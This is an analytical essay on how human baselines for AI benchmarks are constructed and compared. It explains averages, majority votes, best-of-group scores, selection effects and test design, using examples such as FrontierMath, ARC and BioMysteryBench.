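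The differences between participants may not reflect reasoning ability alone. Participants earned $10 whatever their results, plus a possible $1 bonus, and some may not have tried very hard. LeGris and colleagues say that their average describes how a Mechanical Turk worker will typically do at that rate of pay. They also calculated that the average would have been 55.9% if the dropouts had failed every puzzle they didn't attempt, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

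At the time, people given two attempts per puzzle solved 60.2% of the evaluation set, while the better of the two AI systems in the comparison solved 42%. By March 2026, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), leading models had nearly reached the human baselines on this version of ARC, though with far more effort than people need. There are now two harder versions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version rose from 24.03% in the previous year's competition to 91.25% in that year's.

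The third version consists of interactive games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and 70.3% with the standard software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. The median is the right figure for a claim about typical people. But the median player may be a different person on each level, so the 96% doesn't show what share of people would need fewer actions than GPT-6 Astra over the whole game.

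### Experts who barely differ, and doctors who do

How much experts differ depends on the test and on who takes it. Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval of evidence-based*, tested six experts who help compile a database of wildlife conservation research. All six answered the same 45 multiple-choice questions and could search the database. They scored between 91.1% and 97.8%, averaging 94.8%. Ten AI models, given documents from the same database, scored between 86.7% and 97.8%.

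The summary statistics fit only one set of six scores: 41, 42, 43, 43, 43 and 44 correct answers. Their standard deviation is 1.0 questions. If the experts were equally able, luck alone would produce about 1.1, judging by how often they gave different answers to the same question. So these scores are no evidence that the experts differ in ability. They might differ on harder questions, but scores can't vary much on a test where everyone gets almost everything right.

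Iyer and colleagues compared models with what they call a randomly selected human expert. For each question, a program picked one of the six experts at random and compared that expert's answer with the model's. It repeated the whole procedure a million times. Because the program picked again for every question, the "expert" in each round combined answers from up to six people.

This did little harm here, because the six were so alike. It would be badly misleading in the group where half score 90% and half score 30%. On 100 questions, a mixture of those experts would nearly always score between 50% and 70%, although no member of the group scores near that range. A model that scores 70% would beat the mixture about 98% of the time, but it would beat a single expert, chosen at random and kept for all 100 questions, only half the time.

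*Potential of large language models for rapid clinical information support* (Russ, Bedenbender and colleagues, 2026) found much more variation. At a medical congress in Germany in May 2025, 123 doctors and medical students answered the same 15 multiple-choice questions about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They averaged 7.3 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If they had all been equally able, luck would have produced a standard deviation of at most 1.9. Subtracting the variances ($2.9^2 - 1.9^2$) leaves a standard deviation of about 2.2 questions, or 14 percentage points, from real differences between people.

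Job titles explained very little of this variation. The median was 43% for students, 53% for specialists, and 47% for residents, attending physicians and chief physicians, and the differences were not statistically significant. Russ and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to small subgroups, wide variation within each one and the informal setting, and they don't conclude that students know as much as chief physicians. Readers of a baseline that listed only participants' ranks would still have learned almost nothing about how much the scores varied.

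The 13 AI models averaged 13.5 correct answers, more than the best participant's 13. But the three weakest models each scored 11, and 20 participants, or 16%, matched or beat them. If all participants had been equally able, only about six would have done so by luck. "AI outperforms doctors on this test" is therefore true of the averages, but only some of the models beat nearly all of the doctors.

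The setting makes the 14 points harder to interpret. Participants worked unsupervised on a laptop in the exhibition area and took a median of seven minutes to read two case descriptions and answer 15 questions. Some may have rushed, and others may have looked up answers or asked a colleague. The calculation treats any such differences in behaviour as differences in ability.

Experts can also differ less when they have help. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Working alone, they had an average F1 score of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.09. With AI assistance, the average rose to 0.56 and the standard deviation fell to 0.05. A spread measured among people working without AI may therefore overstate how much the same people differ when they use it.

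### Why short tests distort percentiles

Even when researchers publish individual scores, the number of people the model beat is misleading if each person answered only a few questions, because luck makes the observed scores vary more than true ability does.

Suppose experts average 60%, their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each answers ten randomly chosen questions. As in the earlier example, luck roughly doubles the variance, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 21 points. A model whose true score is 75% is one true standard deviation above the mean, which puts it at the 84th percentile. Compared with the observed scores, it is only 15/21, or 0.71, standard deviations above the mean, so it appears to be at the 76th percentile.

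| Questions per expert | Standard deviation of observed scores | Apparent percentile of a model at 75% | Apparent percentile of a model at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.7 points | 72nd | 88th |
| 10 | 21.0 points | 76th | 92nd |
| 20 | 18.3 points | 79th | 95th |
| 50 | 16.4 points | 82nd | 97th |
| 100 | 15.7 points | 83rd | 97th |
| No luck | 15.0 points | 84th | 98th |

The table assumes normal distributions and an exact score for the model. When each expert answers only a few questions, the model's percentile shifts towards the middle, so strong models look weaker than they are and weak models look stronger. With ten questions per expert, a model whose true rank is the 16th percentile would appear at the 24th.

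*H-ARC* gave each participant five puzzles, and a third of the participants on the evaluation puzzles solved everything they tried. Suppose an AI system solves 85% of the puzzles in the full set. A person who is exactly as good as the system has a 44% chance of solving five out of five ($0.85^5$), so many of the participants with perfect scores may be no better than the system, and some may be worse.

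Researchers can correct for this by using the estimated spread in true ability instead of the observed spread, but the correction is only as accurate as that estimate. For the ten experts in the earlier example, the estimated standard deviation of true ability was 14.9 points, with an interval from zero to about 36. That interval places a model scoring 75% anywhere from the 66th to the 100th percentile, before allowing for uncertainty in the mean.

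Asking each person more questions doesn't help if there are too few people. In *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), five computer science undergraduates solved 11 cases from a detective board game, all answering the same 37 questions. They scored 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80 out of a maximum of 3. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, close to the human average, and Leelawat and Griffin place it at the 53rd percentile. The 95% confidence interval for that percentile runs from 0 to 91, or from 1 to 82 if the small number of people is the only source of uncertainty counted.

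GPT-5 scored 2.10, higher than all five students. Leelawat and Griffin put it at the 98th percentile, with an interval from 86 to 100, and call this expert level, meaning the top 5% of people. Five students are too few to observe where the top 5% begins. The percentile comes from fitting a bell curve to their scores and extending it beyond the highest one.

Without assuming a bell curve, the evidence is much weaker. If 45% of such students were better than GPT-5, a random sample of five would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. So the five wins justify 95% confidence only that GPT-5 beats at least 55% of such students. To support "top 5%", it would have to beat 59 students out of 59. The kidney-injury test provides stronger evidence, because none of the 123 participants got all 15 questions right and four AI models did. This suggests that fewer than about 2.4% of such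 congress visitors would match those models under the same conditions.

### Different reasons for different answers

So far, "variation" has meant lasting differences in ability, but answers can also differ for other reasons. The same person may answer differently on different days, and two people who understand a question equally well may disagree about the right answer.

When 60% of the answers to a question are correct, six people in ten may always get it right while the other four never do, or everyone may get it right six times out of ten. These two cases look identical if each person answers only once. Researchers can tell them apart by asking the same people again, once they have forgotten their first answers. In the first case, everyone repeats their earlier result, while in the second only 52% do ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$).

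Asking the same question again doesn't show why four people consistently give the "wrong" answer. If they also do badly on most other questions, they probably know less. If they do well elsewhere and can defend their answer, the answer key may be wrong or the question may have more than one reasonable answer. In that case, attributing the difference to ability would underrate them.

Asking people how confident they are can help distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. Ying and colleagues had participants rate each possible answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and, separately, how sure they were of that rating. On some questions about irony, for example, ratings clustered at both ends of the scale and people were highly confident. This looks like disagreement, since people who were unsure should have reported low confidence. They compare it to the photograph of a dress that people see as different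 colours. An average of everyone's answers would suggest great uncertainty about the colour, even though each viewer is quite certain.

They also separate questions that lack enough information for a definite answer from questions that people read in different ways. A blurred photograph may leave even a careful viewer unsure what it shows, and rewording the question would not help. Better wording would help when people give different answers only because they understood the question differently.

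Mixing up these kinds of variation can make comparisons between people and AI unfair. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared an OpenAI model, ChatGPT Codex 5.2, with entries to a 2016 statistics competition. Each entry was one program that estimated a treatment's effect in each of 7,700 simulated datasets. The organisers had created the data, so they knew the true effects. Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had each submitted one program, and Perrett and colleagues had the model write 20.

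Three of the model's 20 programs didn't run, and five made extreme errors. The two worst were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome being measured. Eight others, which used an existing software package for the difficult part, did about as well as middle-ranking human entries. Typical error varied across the human entries with a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with 58 billion across the model's programs. Perrett and colleagues conclude that the experts were far more consistent.

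But the human figure measures differences between teams, while the model's figure measures how much one system varies when it repeats a task. Nobody asked a human team to repeat the task from scratch 20 times. The teams could also test their programs and discard bad drafts before entering, while every program the model wrote counted. The human figure may also be too low, because the published variation in another measure, the width of the uncertainty intervals, fits a group of 18 entries instead of nine. The organisers probably built the other nine after the competition by combining features of the best methods.

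A fairer comparison would need several independent attempts from each team, under the same rules on testing and discarding drafts as the model, to separate differences between teams from each team's own inconsistency. The existing data do show that running this model once on this task and not checking the result was a large risk, because eight of its 20 programs were useless. A model's average benchmark score would not reveal that risk.

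### When the average is enough

Many decisions arguably don't depend on who is better than whom. Suppose an organisation sends 1,000 questions a year to a large pool of experts and divides the questions evenly among them. If the pool scores 60% overall, the organisation can expect about 600 correct answers, whether everyone scores 60% or half score 90% and half 30%. A model that scores 70% would give it about 700.

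This is right if the people in the baseline resemble the people who do the work, the organisation divides the work as it did before, and each correct answer is worth the same, regardless of who gave it or what else that person got right.

The second condition fails as soon as a manager notices which experts are good. In the group where half the experts score 90%, the manager could send all the questions to that half, if they have time, and expect 900 correct answers. Replacing them with the model would then mean 200 fewer correct answers a year. In the group where everyone scores 60%, the manager has no better expert to send the questions to, so the model is an improvement.

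The third condition fails when a job takes several steps and one mistake ruins it. Suppose each job requires one person to get three questions right in a row, and mistakes are independent. Experts who all score 60% will finish 22% of these jobs ($0.6^3$), and the model at 70% will finish 34%. In the mixed group, the stronger half will finish 73% and the weaker half 3%, for an average of 38%. The model outscores the average expert in both groups, but it finishes fewer of these jobs than the mixed group does, even if the manager assigns the work at random.

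## Averages, majority votes and best-of-group scores

In the fully crossed grid of eight questions, Ana, Ben, Carla and David had a pooled score of 62.5%. On each of the first seven questions, at least one of them was right, so their best-of-group score is 87.5%. If each question has only two possible answers, the correct answer wins the vote on five questions and ties on one. Counting the tie as half a point, their majority-vote score is about 69%. A model that scores 75% would beat the group's average and its majority vote, but not its best-of-group score.

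The gaps can be much larger. Suppose five people take a long test of two-option questions. Each has a 70% chance of getting any question right, and their errors are independent. Their average is 70%. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

$$10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.837$$

At least one person is right unless all five are wrong:

$$1 - 0.3^5 = 0.998$$

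A paper could therefore report the same answers as a human score of 70%, 84% or 99.8%. For $k$ people who each have a chance $p$ of being right, the general formulas are

$$\text{majority vote} = \sum_{i > k/2} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i} \qquad\qquad \text{best of group} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

with an odd $k$ for the vote, so that there are no ties.

A vote helps only if the right answer is popular. On trick questions that each person has a 40% chance of getting right, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Voting works better when people write out their own answers, because wrong answers then rarely match. If no two people make the same mistake, two correct answers out of five are enough, and with the same 40% chance per person the vote is right 66% of the time.

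### Shared blind spots

The 84% and the 99.8% depend on the assumption that errors are independent. On a real test, some questions are hard for everyone, and then a second or third person adds less. In each row of this table, five people average 70%, but the difficulty is spread differently:

| Chance that each person is right | Average | Majority vote | Best of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
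| 90% on half the questions, 50% on the other half | 70% | 75% | 98% |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 25% on the other four | 70% | 64% | 91% |
| 100% on seven questions in ten, 0% on the other three | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the third row, the majority vote scores lower than the average person because, on the hard questions, the one person in four who knows the answer is nearly always outvoted. In the last row, everyone misses the same questions, so a group of any size scores the same as one person.

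The average alone doesn't show which row a benchmark is in. People averaged 64.2% on the harder *H-ARC* puzzles, but for 98.8% of those puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried it found the solution.

### One attempt, a vote, or any of several attempts

A fair comparison combines the model's answers in the same way as the people's. The average person's score corresponds to the model's score on a single attempt, averaged over runs if there are several. A majority vote, like the one among GLUE's five crowdworkers, corresponds to the model's most common answer over several attempts. A best-of-group score corresponds to the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one of $k$ attempts, known as pass@k.

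Extra attempts can raise a model's score considerably, though by less than its single-attempt score would suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had the same chance of solving every task, four independent attempts would have solved 96%, so there are evidently many tasks it nearly always fails.

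Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) examines this in more detail. Epoch AI is a research group that maintains FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It ran GPT-5 on 290 of the problems 32 times:

| Attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
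| 32 | 46% |

Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and gave it another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them.

Other models failed on many of the same problems. When Epoch AI added all its other runs, including those of models from other developers, the share of problems solved at least once rose only to 57%. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had. Different tools helped more than further runs of GPT-5, which had solved just one problem that no other model had.

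Five people with different training may be more like five different models than five runs of one model. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five systems in October. The best system solved nine, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system.

The size of the group also has to match. If $n$ people answered a question and $c$ of them were right, the chance that a random group of $k$ of those people includes at least one correct answer is

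$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If three of ten people answer a question correctly, the chance that a random group includes at least one of them is 53% for groups of two and 92% for groups of five. Averaging this chance over all questions gives a best-of-group score for any group size $k$ up to $n$, the number of people who answered each question. The same formula works for a model's attempts, so researchers who have ten people and 32 model runs can compare the two at $k = 5$.

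### Eight teams on FrontierMath

In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to obtain a human baseline for FrontierMath. About 40 people competed in eight teams of four or five. Some were outstanding undergraduates, and others were specialists who had a PhD or were working towards one. Each team had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions and could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Epoch AI compared the teams with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was then the best on this benchmark.

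| | Questions solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 5 | 22% |
| At least one team | 8 | 35% |

The model beat the average team by less than one question, far too small a margin to rule out chance. It clearly lost to the eight teams combined and solved no question that they had not.

Four or five people shared the work on each team, so even the 19% is a group score and doesn't show how a single mathematician would have done. Team members could discuss the problems and divide them up, so the score isn't a majority vote either. Teams earned two points for each hard question, one for each easier question, and a bonus point for each area of mathematics in which they got anything right, so they weren't trying to maximise the share of questions they solved.

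If every team had had a 19% chance of solving each question, the eight teams would between them have solved 81% of the questions. They actually solved 35% (8 of 23), because their successes fell on the same few questions. On average, more than four teams solved each of those eight questions.

Epoch AI estimates human performance on these 23 questions at about 20% to 30%. It considers 19% too low, because none of the teams had specialists in all four areas that the hard questions covered. It considers 35% too generous, because the teams had eight attempts at each question and the model had one.

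A like-for-like comparison would also have given o4-mini eight attempts. Epoch AI did not report such a result for the competition questions, but it later found that o4-mini solved 33% of the main problem set at least once in 20 runs, compared with 19% in a standard single run. A similar gain on the competition questions would have put the model level with the eight teams combined.

The competition also had a larger share of hard questions than the full benchmark. To estimate a human score for the full benchmark, Epoch AI calculated a separate score for each of the three difficulty tiers and weighted it by that tier's share of all FrontierMath questions:

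| | Tier 1 (undergraduate) | Tier 2 (graduate) | Tier 3 (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the competition | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Share of the competition | 17% | 13% | 70% |
| Share of the full benchmark | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Effect of one question on the new score | 5 points | 13 points | 2.5 points |

The average team's score rose from 19% to about 30%, and the best-of-group score from 35% to 52%. One split that fits both best-of-group figures is four correct out of four in Tier 1, two out of three in Tier 2 and two out of 16 in Tier 3. That makes eight questions in all, and the new score is

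$$0.2 \times \frac{4}{4} + 0.4 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \frac{2}{16} = 0.517$$

More than half of this comes from two correct answers in Tier 2. With one fewer, the score would have been 38%.

Epoch AI could check the method against o4-mini, which had also taken the full benchmark. Reweighting the model's competition results predicts a score of about 37%, but it actually scored 19%, probably because the easier questions in the competition were easier than others in the same tiers. If the method overstated the human scores by the same factor, the 30% and 52% would fall to about 15% and 27%. Nobody knows whether it did, since no team took the full benchmark. Epoch AI still described 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline, although its own check gives good reason to doubt that range.

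According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These probably included some of the 23 competition questions, and a team may have lost a point for a correct answer because the answer key was wrong. The 2025 human scores are therefore not directly comparable with model scores on the corrected version.

Models have since improved far beyond o4-mini. On Tier 4, a set of research problems that Epoch AI added above the three tiers in the competition, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set) and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. In September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem still unsolved by any model, which brings the best-of-group score for models to 100%. Earlier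 in the year, all runs of all models had together solved only 20 of the 48 private problems then in the set, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

### The best specialist on TasteVal

*TasteVal* compares AI models with specialists in AI research. The human baseline for each problem is the best human attempt out of an average of about three. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model six attempts per problem and averaged the results. A model's average result is therefore compared with the best result from two or three people.

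*TasteVal* scores attempts on a continuous scale instead of as pass or fail, so the formula for the best of a group is different. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85, and the best of six 1.27.

Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the baseline, which is more impressive given this advantage for the specialists. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for the specialists too gives almost the same ratio, 2.25. Fable 5.1's ratio was 1.68, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been less efficient than the best specialists. Its lead over an average specialist was probably larger, but Jaffe and Sherburn don't report that comparison.

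Using the best attempt is realistic here because specialists and models could see during the test how well each of their solutions did on a practice set. A laboratory that paid three people to work on the same problem could compare their practice scores and keep the best solution.

The laboratory could also run a model several times and keep the best result, for much less money. An attempt by a specialist cost $9,123 on average, including pay, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the cost of one specialist attempt, the laboratory could run the model 32 times. Comparing equal numbers of attempts is a better way to measure ability, but a buyer would care more about a comparison at equal spending, which would favour the model even more.

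### Up to five experts on BioMysteryBench

BioMysteryBench consists of questions about real biological data, such as which gene researchers had disabled in a set of samples. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (April 2026) reports that up to five experts attempted each question. At least one expert solved 76 of the questions, which Anthropic called "human-solvable". Anthropic checked the rest, removed four that were faulty, and called the remaining 23 "human-difficult". Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in the test, solved 30% of those 23, averaged over five attempts at each.

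The experts' best-of-group score is 76 out of 99, or 77%. Anthropic doesn't give their average score. If five experts attempted every question, their average could be anywhere from 15%, if only one expert solved each of the 76, to 77%, if all five did. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the human-solvable questions and 23.5% on the others, or about 65% overall. That is below the experts' best-of-group score, but it could be far above their average or somewhat below it. Anthropic's statement that current models are "on par with human experts" may well be true, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

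On the 23 difficult questions, the scoring rule favoured the experts. A question counted as solved if any one of up to five experts solved it, whereas the model's score is an average over single attempts. The comparable figure for a model is the share of questions it solved at least once in five attempts. Anthropic's breakdown of Opus 4.6's results implies that it solved nine of the 23 (39%) at least once. Opus 4.6 solved four of those nine in at least four of five attempts, and another four only once or twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also solved nine questions at least once, although fewer of its attempts succeeded.

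By the same rule, two of the models score 39% on these questions. The experts necessarily score 0%, because Anthropic put a question in this group only if every expert had failed it.

Newer models do better on the benchmark as a whole. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard updated on 5 November, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 81.11%, averaged over three runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol second with 79.63%. The published error counts imply that Vals AI used 90 of the 99 questions. Depending on which nine are missing, the experts' best-of-group score on the 90 would be between 74% and 84%. A single attempt by the best model is now about as good as the combined efforts of up to five experts per question. This result is stronger than the 30% because it doesn't depend on selecting the questions that the experts failed.

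### Selection by human success or failure

A question that defeated five experts may not defeat a sixth. If 20% of experts can solve a question, the chance that five randomly chosen experts all miss it is

$$0.8^5 = 0.328$$

or about one in three. With three experts, the chance is 51%. It takes 14 experts to bring it below 5%.

An invented benchmark shows how this affects the scores. Suppose it has 50 questions that 80% of experts can solve, 30 that 20% can solve, and 20 that none can. A panel of five attempts them all, and the researchers sort the questions as Anthropic did. They can expect about 70 human-solvable questions and 30 human-difficult ones. Then a new panel takes the same test:

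| | Human-solvable questions | Human-difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| First panel, best of five | 100% | 0% |
| New panel, best of five | 91% | 22% |
| One new expert | 63% | 7% |

The new experts are no better than the first ones, but they would score 22% on questions labelled as too hard for experts. A model that scored 30% on those questions would lead them by 8 points instead of 30. Nobody knows how large this effect is on BioMysteryBench, because no second panel has attempted the 23 questions.

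Anthropic writes that Claude outperforms panels of five experts on a meaningful fraction of the difficult tasks. That is correct, but the panels solved none of these tasks, so any correct answer would have beaten them. Selecting tasks the same way could also favor people. If researchers collected the human-solvable tasks that Opus 4.6 failed in all five attempts, the experts would score 100% on them and the model 0%.

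The model's successes still show that at least some of the 23 questions can be answered, and that the model found answers several experts had missed. But the 30% doesn't measure how far the model is ahead of experts in general.

Selecting questions can also raise the human score. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests whether models understand that one verb can describe different situations, such as leaving a bank after a conversation and leaving one at the age of 60. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and three native speakers answered each one. Yano and Sasano kept only the questions that at least two of the three answered correctly and at least two found acceptable. They then used the same people's answers to calculate the human baseline, which was 96.3% in English and 94.9% in Japanese.

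If researchers keep only the questions that a majority of people answered correctly, the majority-vote score on those questions is 100% by construction. The average score must rise too, even if the rejected questions were no harder than the others. For example, if three people each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, their average on the questions that at least two of them got right is 81%. The increase comes entirely from removing questions on which they were unlucky.

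Yano and Sasano acknowledge that their human scores may be too high and that a separate round of testing could give lower ones. Their published counts allow a rough check. They count a person as right on an item only if both of its sentence pairs are answered correctly, which is stricter than the rule behind the 96.3%:

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| English | 731 items, 89.4% | 599 items, 93.8% |
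| Japanese | 549 items, 86.2% | 500 items, 91.4% |

The filter added 4 to 5 points. Only part of that increase is bias, because a question that two out of three native speakers get wrong may well be faulty, and removing faulty questions improves the benchmark. The true score on sound questions is probably between the two columns. Testing new participants on only the remaining questions would determine it.

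The bias doesn't matter much for the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% in English, which is above even the inflated human score. But Qwen3.5-27B scored 96.1% when it answered without first reasoning through the question, just below the published human score of 96.3%, and three new people might well score lower than that model.

Some benchmarks consist entirely of questions that no one has managed to answer. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. The human best-of-group score is 0% because the problems were chosen for being unsolved, and the group is every mathematician who had tried them. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and four other AI systems solved none.

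The 3% is GPT-6 Astra's score on Erdős problems that both people and earlier AI systems had left unsolved. "3% against 0%" does not show a small lead over mathematicians, because they have solved many of Erdős's other problems and only open ones were included. The selection also counts against AI, since it excluded several problems that AI systems had solved by August.

### Choosing between the three scores

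The average is the right score when someone will ask one person, or run a model once, and act on the answer. For example, most patients see one doctor about a minor complaint, so the score should measure how often a single doctor is right.

A majority vote is the right human baseline if an organisation collects several opinions and goes with the most common one. Comparing a single model attempt with a vote among five people is then fair only if the organisation would also run the model just once, which it would have little reason to do, since further attempts are usually cheap. But voting across attempts can't correct errors that a model makes consistently, and judging by GPT-5's 32 runs, such errors can be common.

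A best-of-group score describes what a group can achieve only if someone can recognise the right answer. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right and a manager picks one of their answers at random, the result is 70%, not 99.8%. Suppose instead that the manager has a test that accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in five, and picks at random among the answers it accepts. The result is then about 92%:

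$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = 0.92$$

A test like this can take a lot of work to grade. FrontierMath's program can check an answer instantly because the problem's author has already supplied the correct one, but a mathematician working on a new problem has no such program. First Proof needed thirty expert reviewers, meeting for two days, to grade five systems' solutions to ten problems. Knowing that one of the five solutions to a problem is correct is of limited use until someone has worked out which one.

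The tone of a model's answer does not reliably show whether it is correct. Vals AI examined the final messages from failed attempts at BioMysteryBench and found that models overwhelmingly stated wrong answers confidently instead of expressing doubt. So a biologist with five conflicting answers from a model could not simply choose the one that sounded most certain.

Best-of-group scores can also show that questions are answerable, which doesn't require choosing between answers. One person's success is enough, as with the single expert on *FactoryBench*, so Anthropic's 76 human-solvable questions are very probably sound. Anthropic notes that it can't be certain whether a question that neither people nor models have solved is impossible or just extremely hard.

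## How to design and report a baseline that measures differences between people

Averages, majority votes and best-of-group scores all come from the same set of answers, so researchers need to plan who will answer which questions before testing anyone. With a fixed budget, they have to decide how many people to recruit, how many questions each person answers, and how many of those questions other people answer too.

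### How to spend 200 answers

Suppose the budget covers 200 answers from experts who average 60%. As in the earlier examples, their true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points ($V_p = 0.0225$). Question difficulty has a standard deviation of about 22 points ($V_q = 0.05$), which leaves $V_r = 0.1675$ for everything else. The variance model then gives these results:

| Design | Different questions | Standard error of the mean (points) | Typical error when comparing two people (points) |
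|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, 20 separate questions each | 200 | 5.8 | 14.7 |
| 10 experts, the same 20 questions for all | 20 | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 experts, 10 shared and 10 separate questions each | 110 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| 20 experts, 10 separate questions each | 200 | 4.7 | 20.9 |

Among the designs with ten experts, the variance differs only in the part due to question difficulty. This part is $V_q/200$ with 200 different questions and $V_q/20$ with 20. In the mixed design it is $0.0275\,V_q$, because each shared question has ten answers and so counts ten times as much as a separate one.

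The last column shows the error in the difference between two people's scores. If each person answers a different set of $m$ questions, the error is $\sqrt{2(V_q+V_r)/m}$. If they answer the same questions, difficulty affects both scores equally, so $V_q$ drops out of the formula.

Dividing the questions among people is an efficient way to estimate the mean score because it covers more questions. A set of only 20 questions may happen to be unusually easy or hard, and asking ten people the same 20 doesn't correct for that.

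Comparisons between individuals are fairer when everyone answers the same questions, because nobody can score higher by getting easier ones. The gain is modest when questions are assigned at random. Giving everyone the same 20 questions is then about as good as giving each person 26 different ones. Using the same questions matters far more when researchers would otherwise assign them by speciality or let people choose, because differences in difficulty then don't average out.

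Recruiting more people usually reduces the standard error more than asking each person more questions. With 20 experts answering 10 questions each, the standard error is 4.7 points. With ten experts answering 40 separate questions each, it is 5.3 points, even though the researchers pay for twice as many answers. However, each person's score is less accurate when it is based on only 10 questions.

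Extra people also cost money to recruit, instruct and prepare. If preparing one expert costs as much as $c$ answers, the most efficient number of separate questions per person for estimating the mean is

$$m = \sqrt{c \times \frac{V_q+V_r}{V_p}}$$

Here that is about 4 questions when $c$ is 2, 10 when $c$ is 10, and 20 when $c$ is 40. So researchers who pay for many hours of reading before the test, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, have good reason to ask each specialist more than a few questions.

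A small baseline can show that experts differ greatly in ability, but it can't measure precisely by how much. In each of the four designs, the standard error of the estimated $V_p$ is roughly two-thirds of $V_p$. If preparation requires no resources, the most efficient test length for measuring the spread with separate questions is about $(V_q+V_r)/V_p$, or ten questions per person. Even then, it would take about 125 experts to reduce the standard error to a quarter of $V_p$.

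### Shared and rotating blocks

The simplest way to combine the advantages of shared and separate questions is to give everyone one common block and divide the rest. When each person answers many questions, this makes the average score only slightly less precise. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a benchmark about planning physical tasks, ten experts divided 1,200 questions, each answering 120, so each question had one answer. If experts on this benchmark vary as in the example above, the standard error of their average is 4.9 points. If 20 of each expert's 120 questions had been the same for everyone, the standard error would have been 5.0 points, and all ten could have been compared on those 20. However, 180 of the 1,200 questions would have had no human answer.

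The common block has to represent the whole benchmark. If all its questions come from one topic, it will favour people who know that topic. Researchers should draw it at random from every topic and difficulty level, and mix its questions with the others so that people don't answer them when they are unusually fresh or tired.

Rotating blocks are another way to create overlap. Suppose ten experts work on 100 questions in ten blocks of ten. The first expert answers blocks 1 and 2, the second answers blocks 2 and 3, and so on, until the tenth answers blocks 10 and 1. This also takes 200 answers, but every question gets two. The standard error of the mean is 6.0 points, compared with 5.8 for 200 different questions answered once each. Each block also comes first for one expert and second for another, which balances the effects of practice and fatigue.

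In this arrangement, experts share questions only with their neighbours, so comparing the first with the fifth depends on everyone in between. Other arrangements give every pair of people some questions in common. Seven experts and seven blocks are enough:

| Expert | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D |
| 2 | B, C, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |
| 4 | D, E, G |
| 5 | E, F, A |
| 6 | F, G, B |
| 7 | G, A, C |

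Three experts answer each block, and any two experts share exactly one block. If a block has ten questions, each of the seven experts answers 30 of the 70 questions. The researchers then need 210 answers, instead of the 490 they would need if every expert answered every question.

National school assessments work on the same principle, which testing specialists call matrix sampling. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress gives each pupil only part of the question pool and reports results for groups, not individuals. This lets it cover a large curriculum without making anyone sit a test that lasts for days.

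In the human baseline for SuperGLUE's word-meaning task, some questions went to more than one annotator. According to the audit of SuperGLUE by Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, four annotators each answered 100 questions about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and pairs of annotators shared 50 questions. The baseline covered 300 different questions, which is consistent with two such pairs. The annotators were not lexicographers and did not get a list of each word's possible meanings.

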